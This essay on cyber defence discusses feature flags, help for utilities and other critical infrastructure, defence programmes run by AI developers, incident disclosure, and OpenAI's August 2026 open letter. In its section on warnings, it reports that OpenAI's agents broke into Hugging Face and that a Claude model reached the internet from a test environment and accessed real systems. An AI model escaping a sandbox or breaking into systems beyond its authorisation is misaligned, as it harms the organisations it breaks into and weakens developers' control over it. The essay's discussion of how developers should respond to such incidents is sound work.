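In January 2019, Apple temporarily switched off group FaceTime calls for everyone because a flaw let callers listen to people who had not yet answered. Users lost the feature, but they did not have to install anything.

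Several vendors have put video and audio decoders behind flags, at least where an attacker can reach them without the victim clicking on anything. If attackers start exploiting a flaw in one decoder, the vendor can turn it off with less disruption because calls continue with another.

Meta has gone further by compiling two versions of WebRTC, a library for video calls, into one program, with a flag that chooses between them. If the new version causes problems, Meta can quickly move users back to the old one, so it can release updates with less testing. Silvanovich suggests that a vendor could do the same with two different libraries that do the same job. These would be unlikely to share a flaw, whereas two versions of the same library may.

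Flags are fast because the message is tiny and the vendor can test the program with each flag on and off long before an emergency. But someone has to decide in advance which parts may need a switch, and a second library means more code to maintain and more places for bugs. A small open-source project has no server for controlling its users' copies remotely, and many users wouldn't want it to have one. These measures therefore best suit large vendors, which already have the most capacity.

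Any organisation can still use protections that don't depend on a particular patch. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, multi-factor login and thorough logs, as the US and UK standards bodies and cyber agencies have for years. These measures limit what an attacker can do after getting in through an unknown flaw, and make the intrusion easier to notice.

### Power, water and transport

These protections matter most for operational technology, the controllers, software and networks that run physical equipment. Plants may use it for decades. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) explains that operators often can't take such systems offline to patch them, so known flaws can stay unfixed for years. Finding more flaws in an operator's equipment brings little immediate benefit if the operator can't install the patches it already has.

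Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched on 8 October 2026, offers models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that already protect critical infrastructure operators. The eleven founding partners include the security companies CrowdStrike and Dragos, the consultancies Deloitte and PwC, and the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. They are meant to find and fix weaknesses in their customers' systems. Working through these companies is sensible because a water utility with one IT employee can't evaluate a frontier model but may already have a contract with a supplier who can. An equipment maker can also fix a flaw once for all its customers.

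Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, notes that it is still unclear how the programme's partners will test and deploy fixes without disrupting utilities, who will pay for the computing, and whether partners will get the models for free. Anthropic says that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". The company is starting with a small group to learn what works, and there are no results yet.

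Other offers are mainly access and money. In June, Anthropic announced up to $15 million in usage credits for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments. StateScoop reported that smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each, with possible extra places for large local bodies, including districts that run power and water systems. The full $15 million would cover 150 recipients at that maximum. By October, Anthropic said it had given models and technical support to more than half of US states. OpenAI's $1 billion commitment is much larger and starts with operators of essential services in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

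People seeking help for small operators put less emphasis on AI models. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) calls for stronger defences at large water utilities, hands-on help for small ones, and federal support for both. S&P Global reported that APPA, which represents local public power utilities, started its own programme to help members assess and improve their security, including that of their operational technology. An assessment is a better start than a list of new vulnerabilities for a utility that doesn't know which of its controllers are reachable from the internet.

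A model could help with such an assessment. It could read old manuals and network diagrams, list the equipment that has known flaws, and suggest which connections to cut. It could also help an engineer plan to install the most important patches first during the few hours a year when the plant stops for maintenance. These uses draw on skills that models already have. But a mistake can cut off power or water, so someone who knows the plant has to make the changes.

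Government help has been inconsistent. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a central channel for infrastructure operators to work with the federal government and AI developers to patch flaws. It also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the agency best placed to coordinate this work, had already lost funding and staff by April, as Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported. The administration had also proposed further cuts.

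### Warnings and joint response

Defenders also need to notice attacks, and AI developers can help because they see some attackers using their products. A security team wants indicators (the network addresses, file fingerprints and domain names that attackers use) to block an attack, and a description of the attackers' methods to prepare for one.

Developers' public misuse reports are better for teaching defenders what AI-assisted attacks look like than for helping them block specific attackers. Anthropic's *Security* page describes its report of 10 September 2026 as case studies of operations it had disrupted over the previous eight months. Attackers change addresses and domains easily, so any used in January would probably have been useless to defenders by September. Such indicators have to reach defenders within hours or days, through private channels, and a defender who isn't on the mailing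 list doesn't receive them. A small utility is more likely to benefit if its security supplier receives the indicators and adds them to its products automatically.

An AI developer can help defenders even more when its own agents are the attackers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team first tried using commercial models to reconstruct the attack, but had to do it without their help.

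OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, at least 26 days after the break-in. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, released an independent assessment the same day, TechInformed reported. OpenAI's report admitted that the company could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Several weeks is a reasonable time for a detailed public account, especially with an outside review. A victim needs a rougher account much sooner, covering which systems the agents reached, which passwords or keys they took and whether they are still active. In an ordinary attack, no one willing to help the victim has that information, but these agents had run on OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI could assemble much of it from its logs.

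Other developers will also need such a procedure. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. A developer that runs hacking tests could decide beforehand who will contact an affected organisation, within how many hours, and what data its staff may hand over without waiting for lawyers.

### What the August letter commits its signers to

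On 27 August 2026, the day after its report, OpenAI published an open letter calling for a worldwide surge in cyber defence. Nearly 130 organisations signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*.

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* is mostly a list of what each group should do, although the headline calls the letter a pledge. It asks every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and, where it can't patch a system without interrupting an essential service, to add other protections and check that they work. It asks governments to pay for defence where staff and money are short, and to speed up access to capable models. It also asks AI developers to provide "responsible model access, significant funding, training, and hands-on support", make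 agents traceable, and invest in private disclosure and verified fixes.

As TechInformed points out, the letter sets no deadlines, binding requirements or sums of money. A signer could do nothing without breaking a promise. Many signers also sell the tools that the letter urges others to adopt, and governments would pay for some of those tools.

The letter's priorities are still good. They include hands-on help and verified fixes alongside access to models, which matches where the shortages are. Making agents traceable would help in a case like Hugging Face's, because the victim could quickly find out whose agent was attacking and whom to call.

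OpenAI announced its $1 billion commitment a week later, giving outsiders a sum they can check for its part of the letter. The letter also suggests that security companies should measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether the fixes work. AI developers could publish the same figures for the defenders they support. For a water utility, the useful figure would be the number of its known dangerous flaws it had patched or shielded since the help began.
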